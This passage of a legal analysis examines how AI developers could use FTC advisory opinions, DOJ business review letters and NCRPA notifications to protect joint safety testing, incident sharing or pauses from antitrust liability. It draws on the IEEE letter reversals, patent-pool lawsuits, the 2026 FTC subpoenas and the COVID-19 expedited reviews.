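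Parisi attributes the small number of requests for FTC advisory opinions to the procedure's narrow scope, the FTC's discretion and the weak protection an opinion gives, and contrasts it with Australia, where firms can obtain an authorization that protects them from legal action. Weak protection can't be the whole explanation, because health care firms requested opinions anyway. Unlike AI firms, they had policy statements written for their industry, target dates for an answer, and an FTC division of about 40 lawyers and investigators who worked only on health care.

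In 2013, FTC staff reviewed a plan by money-transfer companies to share a database of agents whose contracts had ended because they broke the law or company policies. Staff said they were unlikely to seek enforcement, partly because an outside party would run the database, participation was voluntary, and each company would decide for itself whether to hire a listed agent. An exchange of AI incident reports could copy all three safeguards.

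The second opinion responded to a body that accredits career schools, which asked in 1995 about penalizing schools whose tuition was too high. Staff rejected the idea, citing *Professional Engineers*, the case about the engineers' ban on competitive bidding. They also rejected a milder version that would have made schools justify high fees to students, but accepted a plan to collect and publish tuition figures that were already public.

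### Which agency takes a request

A requester can choose where to file, but the two agencies decide between themselves which will answer. Each must get clearance from the other before taking up a request, as it must before opening an investigation. If both want the matter, their liaison officers compare claims. They can pass a dispute up through more senior officials, and ultimately to the head of the Antitrust Division and the FTC chair.

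An agency's claim to handle a matter rests mainly on its recent experience with the product, especially from an investigation in which it used compulsory powers to obtain documents. In non-merger cases, the agencies also give weight to which of them identified the problem first. Routine clearances generally take a few days, though non-merger ones tend to take longer.

Legal limits sometimes determine which agency handles a request. The FTC has no authority over certain nonprofits and has referred their requests to the Justice Department. The Frontier Model Forum, as a nonprofit, would need to check whether the FTC has authority over it before filing, or its member companies could file in their own names. The FTC also routinely refers possible criminal violations to the Justice Department's Antitrust Division. A pause agreement that looked like a plain restriction on output might therefore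 go to the Division even if the developers had written to the FTC.

### The October 2026 subpoenas

The FTC's bar on matters under investigation could now affect two of the most likely requesters, OpenAI and Anthropic. On September 30, 2026, Walker (2026), in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, reported that the agency was investigating both companies amid scrutiny of security incidents they had not previously disclosed. Two weeks later, the FTC sent each company a civil investigative demand, a type of subpoena. Curi (2026) broke the news in *Scoop*, and the FTC confirmed it to CBS News, which reported it in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

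The FTC's demands to OpenAI and Anthropic are each more than 50 pages long, according to *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (Stanciuc, 2026). The FTC wants marketing materials and documents on security incidents, safeguards, and privacy policies. It also plans to make top executives testify and to send demands to other AI organizations. It is focusing on consumer protection, meaning whether the companies treated their customers unfairly or deceived them.

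As described, the inquiry does not cover most of what the companies might ask about. The bar applies to "the same or substantially the same course of action", and the FTC is looking at what each company did and told its customers. A future agreement to test each other's models or coordinate a pause is a different course of action, even though it also concerns safety.

Other proposals overlap more with the FTC's inquiry. If the companies asked to exchange reports on incidents that the FTC is examining, staff could reasonably tell them to wait. An agreement on common safeguards would be harder still to separate from the inquiry if it adopted the practices that each company already uses. The details of the demands come largely from one unnamed source, and the 50 pages could include questions about cooperation that no one has reported.

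The bar also covers proceedings involving other government agencies, and the rule does not limit this to federal agencies. Eight states sued OpenAI on the day the FTC sent its demands, but their case is about harm to users. The subscribers' lawsuit of September 2026 does concern an alleged agreement to slow development, but private plaintiffs brought it, so on the wording of the rule it would not block a request.

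Even where the bar does not apply, the investigation gives the companies a strong reason not to ask the FTC for an opinion. A request about incident sharing would have to describe the incidents, and nothing in §§ 1.1–1.4 prevents the staff investigating the companies from seeing that description. The companies' lawyers would probably prefer to ask the Justice Department, but the FTC could still object to clearance if it thought the review would interfere with its investigation.

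The two procedures differ most in who answers, how freely a requester can withdraw, and what protection remains if the agency changes its mind:

| | FTC advisory opinion | Justice Department business review letter |
|---|---|---|
| Who answers | Usually staff; sometimes the Commission, by vote | The head of the Antitrust Division or a delegate |
| Conduct covered | Proposed conduct only | Proposed conduct only |
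| Matters under investigation | Ordinarily refused | No separate bar, but the Division can refuse any request |
| Withdrawal | The FTC can refuse it | Allowed at any time, though the Division can still act |
| If the agency changes its mind | The Commission will not pursue past good faith reliance on its own opinion; staff advice carries no such promise | The rule contains no equivalent promise |
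| Publication | Request and advice, once the requester has the answer | Request and answer at once, supporting papers within 30 days |
| Usual wait | Several months | Three to six months |
| Recent use | Apparently one competition opinion since 2020 | Nine letters in 2020, then dormant until July 2026 |

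## What a favorable letter protects against and what it leaves open

A favorable business review letter makes a suit by the Antitrust Division unlikely. The FTC, the states, private plaintiffs and foreign authorities can still challenge the same plan, though judges have given the Division's views some weight. For AI developers, private suits are probably the most serious remaining risk. Their subscribers have already brought one, and a letter does not reduce the damages they could win.

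### What the Division can still do

Under paragraph 9 of the Department of Justice's rule, a letter states the Division's intention only as of the date of the letter. The Division stays "completely free" to bring any case it later believes the public interest requires. It does not have to show that the facts have changed or that the requester misled it, and the rule does not require it to give a warning first.

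Suppose the Division tells OpenAI and Anthropic in January that it has no present intention to challenge their joint tests. A new Division head who takes office in March could sue to stop the tests and also claim that the completed ones broke the law. If the companies had an FTC advisory opinion instead, the FTC's rule on good faith reliance would prevent it from challenging the completed tests, but the Division has no such rule.

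Requesters are safer from criminal charges. According to the same paragraph, when the Division has said it does not intend to sue, it has "never exercised its right to bring a criminal action" against conduct that the requester fully and truthfully disclosed when making the request. The rule dates from 1977, and the Division repeated the claim in 2020, so the record appears to span at least four decades.

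That sentence describes past practice, and the words "its right" show that it is not a promise. A prosecution would still be very hard to win, because executives who had described their plan to the government in advance could argue convincingly that they never meant to break the law. But this protection depends on what the developers disclosed. If they had left out an understanding about release dates, they could not cite this record to defend it.

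The Division also has a practical reason to stand by its letters, since few firms would request one if the Division often sued over plans it had cleared. In 2021 Michael Carrier, a law professor at Rutgers, knew of only one letter that the Division had retracted or updated. That case shows how a letter can lose much of its value without a lawsuit.

### The IEEE letter of 2015 and its reversals

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) develops technical standards, including those for Wi-Fi. A device that follows a standard often has to use technology that other companies have patented. IEEE asks the owners of these standard-essential patents to promise to license them on reasonable terms, but patent owners and manufacturers disagree about what is reasonable.

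In 2014 IEEE asked the Division to review a new patent policy that favored manufacturers on two points. A patent owner could seek a court order against a manufacturer only if the manufacturer refused to comply with the outcome of a patent suit, including a first appeal. The policy also recommended basing royalties on the value of the smallest component that used the patent, which usually produces a lower figure than basing them on the value of the whole device.

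The Division answered favorably on February 2, 2015. The Department of Justice announced that it would not challenge the policy. The Division had found that the new policy would help companies adopt standards and license the patents efficiently, according to Perlman (2021), in *Does DOJ's Rebranding Of Patent Policy Letter Hint At More?*

On September 10, 2020, under a new administration, Delrahim, the head of the Division, sent IEEE a supplement to the letter. He called this an "extraordinary step" and gave two main reasons (Delrahim 2020). IEEE and others had cited the 2015 letter as an endorsement of the policy, when the Division had said only that it did not intend to challenge the policy. He also considered the letter's analysis out of date. In his view, the Division had worried too much about patent owners demanding excessive royalties and had ignored manufacturers that used patented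 technology but refused to pay for it.

Some of Delrahim's evidence was new. Two appeals courts had since accepted royalties based on the whole device. Patent owners had also become less cooperative, declining to promise reasonable terms in 77 percent of the assurance letters they filed for Wi-Fi between January 2016 and June 2019. But he also relied on policy statements that the Department itself had issued or withdrawn since 2015. The letter no longer matched the Division's position because the Division had changed that position.

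Delrahim did not threaten a suit in the supplement, but he encouraged IEEE to consider changing the policy and said his analysis would govern wherever the two letters disagreed. The law firm White & Case concluded in *DOJ Antitrust Division quietly walks back prior administration-era support* that he had "effectively gutted" the earlier letter. In *The DOJ 2020 Business Review Letter to IEEE*, Kallay (2020) defended the supplement as restoring balance. Kallay was then a head of antitrust at Ericsson, which owns many such patents, and later became a senior official at the Division.

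The next administration reversed course within months. The Division restored the 2015 letter to its original state in a statement dated April 15, 2021, according to MLex's *US DOJ restores 2015 business review letter on IEEE's patent policy* (2021). It removed a watermark it had placed on the letter and moved the supplement to the competition advocacy section of its website, where it posts its views on policy. According to Perlman, the Division had apparently changed the website before explaining the change.

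Legally, very little happened to IEEE. The Division never sued, and its 2015 letter had stated only a present intention not to. But the Division adopted the letter's reasoning in 2015, rejected it in 2020 and restored it in 2021. A company deciding whether to follow the policy could not have known which position the next head of the Division would take. Carrier told Perlman that it would not be a positive development if each new head withdrew letters he or she disagreed with. Christopher Kelly, a lawyer at Mayer Brown, asked whether the Division meant to issue "successive, warring business review letters".

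AI policy is at least as contested as patent policy, so the same could easily happen to a letter on AI safety. The risk is greatest for a permanent program such as incident sharing, which would probably outlast the officials who reviewed it. Developers could limit the damage by designing the program so they can stop it quickly. They should also avoid telling customers that the government has approved it, since that was Delrahim's main complaint about IEEE.

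### The FTC, the states and foreign authorities

A letter states only the Division's intention, so the FTC could still challenge a plan that the Division has cleared. This is unlikely, because the FTC agrees before the review begins to let the Division handle the request, and giving the same firms opposite answers would embarrass both agencies.

The Division and the FTC have disagreed in public before, however. After the FTC sued the chipmaker Qualcomm over its patent licensing, the Division argued against the FTC in the appeals court, as Perlman recounts. The FTC also enforces consumer protection law, which a business review does not cover. If two developers had a letter for exchanging incident reports, the FTC could still ask whether either had deceived its customers about the incidents.

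The states have more reason to disagree with the Division. State attorneys general answer to their own voters and often belong to a different party from the president. They can still sue after a federal official decides not to bring a case. But the letter would give the developers a good argument against a state suit, and an attorney general with a small antitrust staff might hesitate to attack a plan that federal economists had studied and found harmless.

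The same is true abroad, where AI developers also sell their products. The European Union, for instance, has its own rules on joint research, which Felstead quotes in making the case for cooperation among AI labs. Developers could use a letter from the Division to help explain a plan to officials there, but they would need separate advice on whether the plan was lawful.

Foreign authorities can also use a letter in ways the Division did not intend. In 2017 Korea's competition agency penalized Qualcomm and relied on the IEEE letter in its decision, citing the Department's supposed support for IEEE's limits on court orders. Qualcomm had not requested the letter. A 2019 policy report for the European Commission described the IEEE letter and others as "soft precedent" for standards bodies. Delrahim objected to both uses. If the Division cleared a joint testing program partly because the developers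 promised to keep release dates secret, a foreign regulator might treat that promise as a standard for everyone else.

### How judges have treated letters in private suits

Private plaintiffs can sue over a plan that has a favorable letter, and several have. The best examples involve patent pools, in which companies combine their patents and offer one license to the whole set. A pool resembles safety cooperation in that competitors run it together, and its effect on competition depends on whether they keep the promises they made to the Division.

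In *Matsushita Elec. Indust. Co. v. Cinram Intern., Inc.*, Chief Judge Robinson (2004) considered a pool of DVD patents that six companies had formed, including Matsushita, Hitachi and Toshiba. The companies asked for a business review in October 1998 and received a favorable letter in June 1999. They had promised, among other things, that each member would also license its patents individually on fair terms. Matsushita later sued Cinram, a Canadian DVD manufacturer that competed with some of the members, for patent infringement. Cinram argued that the promise of individual licenses was empty, responded with four antitrust claims and asked for treble damages.

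The letter did not get these claims dismissed at the start. The judge narrowed the dispute to whether Cinram could realistically have obtained individual licenses, and the two sides gathered evidence on it. Cinram showed that licenses from four of the six members would cost 11 cents a disc, compared with 5 cents for the whole pool. It also showed that some members had taken a year or more to answer other manufacturers' inquiries about individual licenses. The judge still ruled for Matsushita, because Cinram had never tried to negotiate an individual license and the higher price did not make one unrealistic unless it exceeded the value of the patents.

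The judge turned to the letter only after this analysis. She wrote that she was "strongly persuaded by the DOJ's conclusions" because of the Department's experience with complex pools. It is hard to tell how much this mattered, because she had already rejected Cinram's main arguments and, in a footnote, doubted that Cinram had suffered an antitrust injury. The letter probably made the decision easier, but Matsushita still spent almost 22 months defending itself.

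Two Chinese DVD manufacturers brought a class action against the members of a different pool, Philips, Sony, Pioneer and LG, alleging that they had conspired to fix the price of licenses. The Division had reviewed this pool too and found that it offered substantial competitive benefits. The manufacturers lost. The court did not have to follow the Division's letter. But according to vLex's *Antitrust Claims Against Patent Pool*, the features the Division had looked for, such as whether the pool included only valid and essential patents, were relevant to the court's own analysis.

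In a third case, *Nero AG v. MPEG LA, L.L.C. et al*, the software company Nero alleged that MPEG LA, which administered a pool of video patents, had misled the Department when it asked for a business review letter and had later added hundreds of unnecessary patents to prolong its monopoly. Judge Pfaelzer dismissed the suit in November 2010, before the parties had exchanged evidence.

MPEG LA won partly because of the papers it had given the Department. Nero named six patents that it claimed were unnecessary later additions. Three of them were on the list of 27 that MPEG LA had submitted with its original request, so they could not be later additions. The other three expired before some of the original patents, so adding them could not have extended the period of patent coverage. Pfaelzer could consider the list at this early stage because Nero had made the submission part of its own case.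 She did not treat the letter as a bar to the suit.

The defendants won all three cases, but this is weaker evidence for the value of letters than it seems. The Division gives favorable letters to plans it thinks are lawful, so requesters should win most of the time with or without one. All three cases also concern patent pools, which the Department knows well, so a judge might give less weight to its first letter on AI safety, and would probably give even less to a letter the Division had since disowned, as it did with IEEE's.

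The Nero case should encourage AI developers to make a detailed and accurate request. If subscribers later claimed that a joint testing program had secretly grown into an agreement on release dates, the developers could show the court what they had told the Division and compare it with what they did. The same request would be very damaging if the program had changed.

### Buist v. Anthropic

A favorable letter would not prevent private suits such as *Buist v. Anthropic PBC*, which is pending. Four consumer subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in the federal court for the Northern District of California on September 18, 2026. They are AI users from Florida and California, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*.

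The plaintiffs allege that the four companies violated Section 1 by agreeing to improve their competing products more slowly. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the complaint relies on executives' public statements and press reports, with no internal documents or confidential witnesses. The plaintiffs say the companies proposed, accepted and confirmed the agreement in public. They do not allege that the companies' safety concerns are fake.

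The four plaintiffs argue that a coordinated slowdown would harm consumers by giving them less for the price of a subscription, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. They want treble damages, an injunction and a jury trial. The suit is a proposed class action, so they would represent many other subscribers if the judge certified the class. As of early December 2026, the court does not appear to have ruled on the claims.

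The plaintiffs also point out that no waiver exists, that Congress has passed no exemption, and that no agency compelled the companies' conduct. All three points would still hold if the companies had a favorable letter, because a letter is neither a waiver nor an exemption, and the Division does not compel a plan by declining to challenge it.

In the complaint, the plaintiffs treat the companies' public exchange over a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating. Other plaintiffs could use a published business review request in the same way. A joint request followed by the cooperation it describes would greatly help them meet the *Twombly* requirement, but they would still have to show that the agreement was unreasonable. On that question, the letter would help the developers, as it helped Matsushita.

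### What the NCRPA adds

A letter may help developers win a private suit, but unlike the National Cooperative Research and Production Act (NCRPA), it doesn't limit the judgment if they lose. Congress passed the first version of the act in 1984, after companies complained that the threat of litigation was holding back joint research, and extended it to joint production in 1993.

The act first protects a qualifying joint venture by requiring courts to judge it under the rule of reason rather than the per se rule, whether the plaintiff sues under federal antitrust law or a similar state law. The venture does not have to notify anyone to get this treatment. In judging the venture's effects, the court must consider the market for research and development as well as the market for products, and must consider worldwide capacity where appropriate. The requirement to consider worldwide capacity could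 help American AI developers, because it would give a court reason to count Chinese competitors when measuring how much competition remained.

The statute defines a joint venture broadly, to include experiments, the systematic study of phenomena, the testing of engineering techniques, and the collection and exchange of research information. Felstead thinks it would probably include joint work on ways to probe models for dangerous behavior and the exchange of technical benchmarks. He cites the phrase "testing of models", which in a 1984 statute probably meant physical or engineering models, but the rest of the definition is broad enough to support his conclusion without it.

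The guarantee might not cover AI developers who cooperate informally, for example by having researchers share results by email, because it applies to anyone "making or performing a contract" to carry out a joint venture. Felstead sees this as a possible gap, and the developers can close it by signing an agreement.

The venture gets the limit on damages only if it notifies both the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of signing, naming its members and describing its nature and objectives. It must file again when its membership changes. The government then publishes a short general notice in the Federal Register, the daily journal of federal agencies. Neither agency approves the venture or studies its effects on competition, so the developers avoid most of the disclosure and delay of a business review.

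After a valid notification, a successful plaintiff recovers actual damages, normally with interest, instead of treble damages. This limit applies to private suits and to suits by states on behalf of their residents, including those under similar state laws. It covers only conduct within the scope of the notification and suits filed after the notification takes effect. The defendants in *Buist* therefore could not use a new notification to reduce the damages in that case.

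The NCRPA also lets a joint venture that defeats an antitrust claim recover its attorneys' fees if the claim was frivolous, unreasonable, without foundation or in bad faith. In an ordinary antitrust case, a winning defendant pays its own attorneys. The NCRPA rule gives the venture some protection against weak suits. Plaintiffs still collect fees when they win, and they do not owe the venture's fees if they lose a reasonable case.

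The protection ends where the developers begin to restrict what each of them sells. The statute excludes these kinds of conduct from its definition of a joint venture, among others:

- exchanging information about costs, sales, prices or marketing that the venture does not reasonably require
- agreements that restrict the marketing, distribution or provision of a member's products or services, with some exceptions
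- agreements that restrict a member's other research and development, unless the venture needs the restriction to protect proprietary information
- dividing a market with a competitor.

A coordinated pause would probably fall under the second or third exclusion. A promise not to release a model restricts the provision of a product, and a promise to stop training one restricts a member's own research. The developers would then lose the guarantee of rule of reason treatment and the limit on damages, and would have to defend the pause under ordinary antitrust law, which may still permit it.

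Felstead proposes a narrow amendment that would let the statute cover pauses for safety. Developers would have to tie each pause to a specific danger, such as a newly discovered capability, and agree on it through a transparent, reviewable and time-limited process. Until Congress passes something like this, developers could put their joint tests in a notified venture, but they should not expect it to protect an agreement on what happens when a model fails.

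A 2004 amendment also lets a standards body limit the damages it may owe by notifying the agencies. Felstead suggests, as a topic for further work, that a shared auditor of AI models might qualify. Even if it did, the limit would protect the auditor but generally not the competing developers that helped write the standard, and they would remain exposed to treble damages.

### A hypothetical example: $120 million in harm

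In this hypothetical example, three AI developers sign a contract to test one another's models and exchange the results. Subscribers later sue, and a court finds that the exchange unreasonably weakened competition because each developer could see that the others were not about to overtake it. The subscribers prove $120 million in harm, or $10 for each of 12 million people. The court awards them another $15 million for their lawyers.

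Without a notification under the NCRPA, the court triples the damages to $360 million, and the developers owe $375 million in total. With a notification, they owe $135 million plus some interest. A favorable letter changes neither total. An antitrust plaintiff can collect the full judgment from a single defendant, so any one of the three developers could have to pay the whole amount.

The letter might make a loss less likely, though. Suppose the subscribers would have a 10 percent chance of winning if there were no letter, and that a letter would cut this to 5 percent. Multiplying each chance by the amount at stake gives the expected cost of the suit:

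| Protection | Owed after a loss | Assumed chance of losing | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $375 million | 10% | $37.5 million |
| Letter alone | $375 million | 5% | $18.75 million |
| Notification alone | $135 million | 10% | $13.5 million |
| Letter and notification | $135 million | 5% | $6.75 million |

On these assumptions, notification reduces the expected cost of private suits more than a letter does. A letter alone would reduce it more only if it brought the chance of losing below 3.6 percent. Nobody has good data on how much a letter improves a defendant's chances, so the exact comparison means little. But notification is certain to remove almost two thirds of the cost of a loss, and it takes far less work. The main reason to get a letter is that it makes a suit by the Division unlikely, which notification does not do.

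The calculation changes if the developers agree to more than the NCRPA covers. Suppose $80 million of the harm came from the exchange of test results and the other $40 million came from a side agreement to hold back new models. The court would award $80 million for the exchange and triple the rest to $120 million, for a total of $200 million before fees. The side agreement would account for 60 percent of the damages, though it caused only a third of the harm. The developers would also have no guarantee that the court would judge the side agreement under the rule of reason, and they could not rely on their letter to protect it if they had not disclosed it to the Division.

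## The expedited COVID-19 reviews of 2020

In March 2020 American hospitals were running short of masks and gowns. Their distributors wanted to work together to find more and could not wait months to learn whether the government would sue. The Justice Department and the FTC promised to answer some requests within a week, and in at least five letters the Department's Antitrust Division came close to that deadline or beat it. These letters are the obvious precedent for a fast review of AI safety plans. But most of the plans they covered aimed to make or deliver more of a product, and federal agencies directed most of them.

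### The joint statement of March 24, 2020

The Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission set out the fast track in their *Joint Antitrust Statement Regarding COVID-19*. Firms in any industry could use it if they were responding to the emergency. The agencies aimed to answer every COVID-19 request quickly, but set a target of seven calendar days only for requests about public health and safety. Hotel chains that wanted to work together to cope with the loss of guests, for example, would probably have had no target date.

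The seven days began once the agency had "all necessary information", much like the Division's ordinary 90-day target. Arnold & Porter warned clients in *US Antitrust* (2020) that an answer within seven days of first contact was unlikely. But the firms whose letters the Division published all received answers within eight days of the dates of their requests. Some may have talked to the Division before filing, which those dates would not show.

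A requester had to send an email with:

- an explanation of how the plan related to COVID-19
- a description of the plan and the reasons for it, including the participants, products, area and duration
- any contracts or other documents that set out the arrangement
- the names of the major customers it expected
- any available information about the competitive importance of other suppliers
- a contact person.

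This is much less than the Division's standard list for a joint venture, and the Division could accept further answers orally.

The Division's stated intention lasted for one year, after which the firms could use the fast track again to ask for a renewal. The Division could still sue at any time, including during that year.

The agencies also described cooperation that they thought was usually lawful without a letter, such as joint research, most joint purchasing by health care providers, and sharing technical know-how but not company-specific prices, wages, output or costs. They promised to process NCRPA notifications quickly and to take the emergency into account when they judged a plan. But they warned that they would pursue agreements that raised prices, lowered wages, decreased output or reduced quality. The fast track changed the timetable and the paperwork but not the law. Law360's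 *'No Relaxation' Under COVID-19, FTC Antitrust Chief Says* reports that Ian Conner, the FTC's competition chief, told antitrust lawyers in April 2020 that there was "no relaxation of antitrust rules here".

The FTC offered the same service for advisory opinions. These opinions would also have lasted a year, according to the law firm Nelson Mullins (2020), but the FTC does not appear to have issued any.

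### The hurricane procedure of 2005

The agencies had a model for the fast track. According to the Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission Announce Expedited Antitrust Procedure and Guidance* (2005), they promised on September 27, 2005, to answer requests about rebuilding after Hurricanes Katrina and Rita within five business days, while ordinary reviews then took at least 90 days. The Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission's *DOJ Business Reviews and FTC Staff Advisory Opinion Letters* lists almost word for word the same required information as the 2020 procedure, and the answers also lasted one year.

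The 2005 promise was stronger in one respect, because the five days ran from receipt of the request and requesters had to send only what they could reasonably provide. The agencies promised to answer "as specifically as possible", so a request with little information would get a vaguer answer on time rather than a later one, as in 2020. Two AI developers that had just found the same dangerous flaw in their models might prefer the 2005 terms, since even a rough answer within a week would tell them whether they could discuss it.

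The agencies issued similar joint statements after Hurricanes Harvey and Irma in 2017 and Hurricane Ida in 2021, according to Competition Policy International's *DOJ Warns Against Collusion/Fraud in Hurricane Ida Relief Efforts*.

### Medical supplies under FEMA's direction

The medical distributors McKesson, Owens & Minor, Cardinal Health, Medline and Henry Schein filed the first COVID-19 request on March 30, 2020. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) had asked them to help find and deliver protective equipment and medication. The Department of Justice's Antitrust Division answered five days later, on a Saturday, in *McKesson Corporation, Owens & Minor, Inc., Cardinal Health, Inc., Medline Industries, Inc* (2020).

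The distributors planned to help the agencies deal with bottlenecks at foreign suppliers, find new sources and send supplies to the worst-affected areas. They were already taking part in Project Airbridge, in which the government flew in medical supplies from abroad. They would also help FEMA negotiate prices. This would normally raise antitrust concerns, but each distributor would discuss prices only with FEMA, not with the other distributors.

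The Division's main argument was about who was in charge. The antitrust laws do not reach federal agencies, and courts have extended this immunity to private firms that meet two conditions:

1. An agreement with a federal agency, or a clearly defined federal policy, compels the firms to collaborate.
2. A federal agency supervises what they do.

The Division concluded that much of the plan met both. The distributors would act under agreements with FEMA and make any decision on prices, output or allocation at its direction. For work that the agencies had only requested, the Division weighed benefits against harms and found that faster delivery of scarce equipment outweighed any "hypothetical anticompetitive harm".

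The distributors acknowledged that they would sometimes need to talk without an official on the call, and they accepted six safeguards for those conversations. They would collaborate only to further government policy, and would not use the work to raise prices or to reduce output or quality. If an agency asked for sensitive information, they would make all reasonable efforts to send it to that agency alone. They would stop once the shortages no longer required their help, formally dissolve the collaboration and notify the Department in writing. Finally, they would work with the Department to restrict access to any sensitive material they had produced.

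The Division also made an exception to its practice of reviewing only proposed conduct. Parts of the plan were already under way, but Makan Delrahim, the head of the Division, wrote that the national emergency made it appropriate to consider the request. He made the same exception for AmerisourceBergen and the antibody makers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already cooperate in some areas and could cite these cases to ask for a similar exception, but they would need a reason as strong as a declared emergency.

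AmerisourceBergen, another distributor, filed a request on April 14. Its plan overlapped heavily with the first one and included work with the same five companies, but AmerisourceBergen had not joined their request, so it needed its own letter. The Department of Justice's Antitrust Division answered on April 20 in *AmerisourceBergen Corporation Business Review Request Pursuant to COVID-19 Expedited Procedure* (2020).

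One of AmerisourceBergen's tasks was to deliver donated hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that some doctors were then giving to COVID-19 patients, from the national stockpile. The government told the company how much it would receive and where to send it, and did not reveal its instructions to the other distributors. The company charged nobody for the drug or the delivery. It had not yet signed a contract with FEMA, but the Division was satisfied that it was acting at the government's direction within a clearly defined federal program.

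The safeguards were the same, except that AmerisourceBergen would not help FEMA with price terms at all. It could agree with rival distributors on which data fields to report, but could not show them what it entered. AI developers could treat incident reports the same way, by agreeing on a common form and sending the completed forms only to an outside body.

### Pork producers and the surplus hogs

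The request from the National Pork Producers Council, a trade group for hog farmers, came closest to a plan to reduce output. COVID-19 had closed many meat-packing plants, and farmers could not sell the hogs they had raised for those plants. They also could not wait for the plants to reopen, because a hog above a certain weight no longer fits the equipment. Many farmers had decided to kill the animals, but most lacked the facilities to do so humanely in large numbers.

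The National Pork Producers Council filed its *Urgent COVID-19-Related Request for a Business Review Letter* (2020) on May 8. It wanted to help the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) organize the killing and disposal of these hogs, and to advise its members on how to do it. The Division replied favorably on May 15 in the Department of Justice's *National Pork Producers Council Business Review Request Pursuant to COVID-19 Expedited Procedure* (2020).

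If hog farmers agreed on how many animals to destroy, they would restrict output and probably raise the price of pork. Two features of the plan reduced this risk. A USDA center would tell farmers where to take their hogs, but each farmer would decide alone whether to kill any and how many. The Division also understood that the program would cover only hogs that had become unsellable because the plants had closed, so it would not remove meat that could have reached a store.

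The Division also did not object to the group sharing information about methods, equipment and disposal rules without any official involved. But it warned that it would have "serious concerns" if anyone in the industry, such as the meat processors, coordinated in ways that made it easier to restrict output. It gave no opinion on the processors' exchanges of information with the government, which the request did not cover.

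### A common standard for blood plasma

The Division issued the plasma letter in January 2021, but under the same procedure. The requesters were Baxalta, Emergent BioSolutions, Grifols and CSL Plasma, which compete to collect blood plasma and turn it into treatments. Each was developing a COVID-19 treatment from the plasma of people who had recovered. Their lawyers filed the request on January 5, and the Division answered on January 12, eight days before a new administration took office.

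The federal government was already paying blood banks to collect this plasma for direct transfusion. The Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), a part of HHS, wanted the companies to be able to use whatever was left over. For that, the blood banks needed a single set of quality rules that suited all four manufacturers. The Department of Justice's *Request for COVID-19-Related Business Review Letter* (2021) describes how they would write one:

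1. BARDA drafts the rules and sends them to each company.
2. Each company comments to BARDA alone, without showing its comments to the others.
3. BARDA combines the comments, which conceals who asked for which change.
4. BARDA holds at least one joint meeting to settle the text. The companies talk to one another only with a BARDA official present, and their lawyers attend any live discussion.
5. BARDA takes the final version to the blood banks and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for approval.

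The companies would discuss technical matters such as testing, labeling and storage, but not prices, how much plasma they collected or how much of each treatment they expected to make.

This time the Division applied the rule of reason instead of relying on federal immunity. It found little risk of harm and concluded that the shared standard would put the plasma to use faster. It noted that a purely technical exchange can do harm by helping competitors collude on "the upper bounds of quality", but it saw little danger of this here, mainly because most of the rules came from FDA regulations.

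That warning matters for joint AI safety standards because developers who agree on a common test could come to an understanding that nobody will spend money to exceed it. They would also find it harder to reassure the Division, because no regulator has written comparable federal rules for AI models that they could adopt.

The plasma companies had signed a confidentiality agreement describing what they could share, and they asked the Department to keep the agreement out of the public file. The Department found good cause and agreed. An AI developer could hope for similar treatment of a testing protocol, even in a one-week review.

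### Antibody makers with no agency in charge

On July 15, 2020, six companies developing antibody treatments for COVID-19 asked to exchange information about their factories. Their lawyer was Thomas Barnett, who had announced the hurricane procedure in 2005 as acting head of the Division. The Division answered on July 23 in the Department of Justice's *Eli Lilly and Company, AbCellera Biologics, Amgen, AstraZeneca, Genentech, and GSK* (2020).

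Antibody drugs come from living cells that grow in steel tanks of up to 20,000 liters. Few factories can make them at scale, and a factory can take several months to switch to a new drug. One report estimated the likely demand for a COVID-19 antibody at more than 25 million doses, nearly half the number of antibody drug doses sold in the United States in 2019. No company could make that much alone, and none knew whose drug would work. A company with a successful drug could find a factory for it sooner if it already knew what capacity the others had available.

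The companies wanted to share technical details of their factories and processes, their supplies of raw materials, and the capacity each could make available for COVID-19 drugs. Capacity information is sensitive because competitors who know one another's limits can more easily restrict production together. The Division accepted the exchange because it expected production to increase and because the companies had limited the exchange's scope. Each would decide alone how much capacity to set aside, and would disclose only that amount, not its total. They would not discuss costs, prices or research plans, or decide together which customers to serve or whether to build more factories.

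The Division said it would have been concerned if the companies had agreed to move capacity away from their other drugs to raise those drugs' prices, or had divided up the markets for them. The pandemic would not have excused either arrangement. The Division also pointed out that the companies were not doing research together, so each still had a reason to develop a better treatment than the others.

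The World Law Group (2020), a network of law firms, noted that this plan, unlike the distributors', did not involve direct collaboration with the government. The companies had talked to HHS about how to meet demand, but no official ran the exchange or attended it. The Division relied on the companies' account, a limited investigation and public sources, and finished in eight days. This is the best evidence that the Division could quickly review an AI safety plan that the developers ran themselves.

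### The five letters compared

| Requesters | Request | Answer | Days | Plan | Who directed it | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| McKesson and four other distributors | March 30, 2020 | April 4, 2020 | 5 | Find and deliver protective equipment and medication | FEMA and HHS | April 2021 |
| AmerisourceBergen | April 14, 2020 | April 20, 2020 | 6 | Find and deliver medication and other supplies | FEMA and HHS | April 2021 |
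| National Pork Producers Council | May 8, 2020 | May 15, 2020 | 7 | Dispose of unsellable hogs | Mostly USDA; each farmer chose the number | May 2021 |
| Eli Lilly and five other antibody makers | July 15, 2020 | July 23, 2020 | 8 | Exchange data on factories and supplies | The companies | July 2021 |
| Baxalta and three other plasma companies | January 5, 2021 | January 12, 2021 | 7 | Write a common quality standard | BARDA | January 2022 |

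Under the fast track, the average wait between request and answer was 6.6 days. Previously, the wait had been 127 days, according to Lent and Keskey's *Competitor Collaborations During COVID-19* (2020).

In every case the competitors kept prices and similar commercial data from one another, limited the plan to the pandemic, and expected it to end when the need did. Government direction was common but not essential, as the antibody letter shows. The Division also told every requester that its review was "less thorough" than usual and that nobody should apply its answer outside the pandemic.

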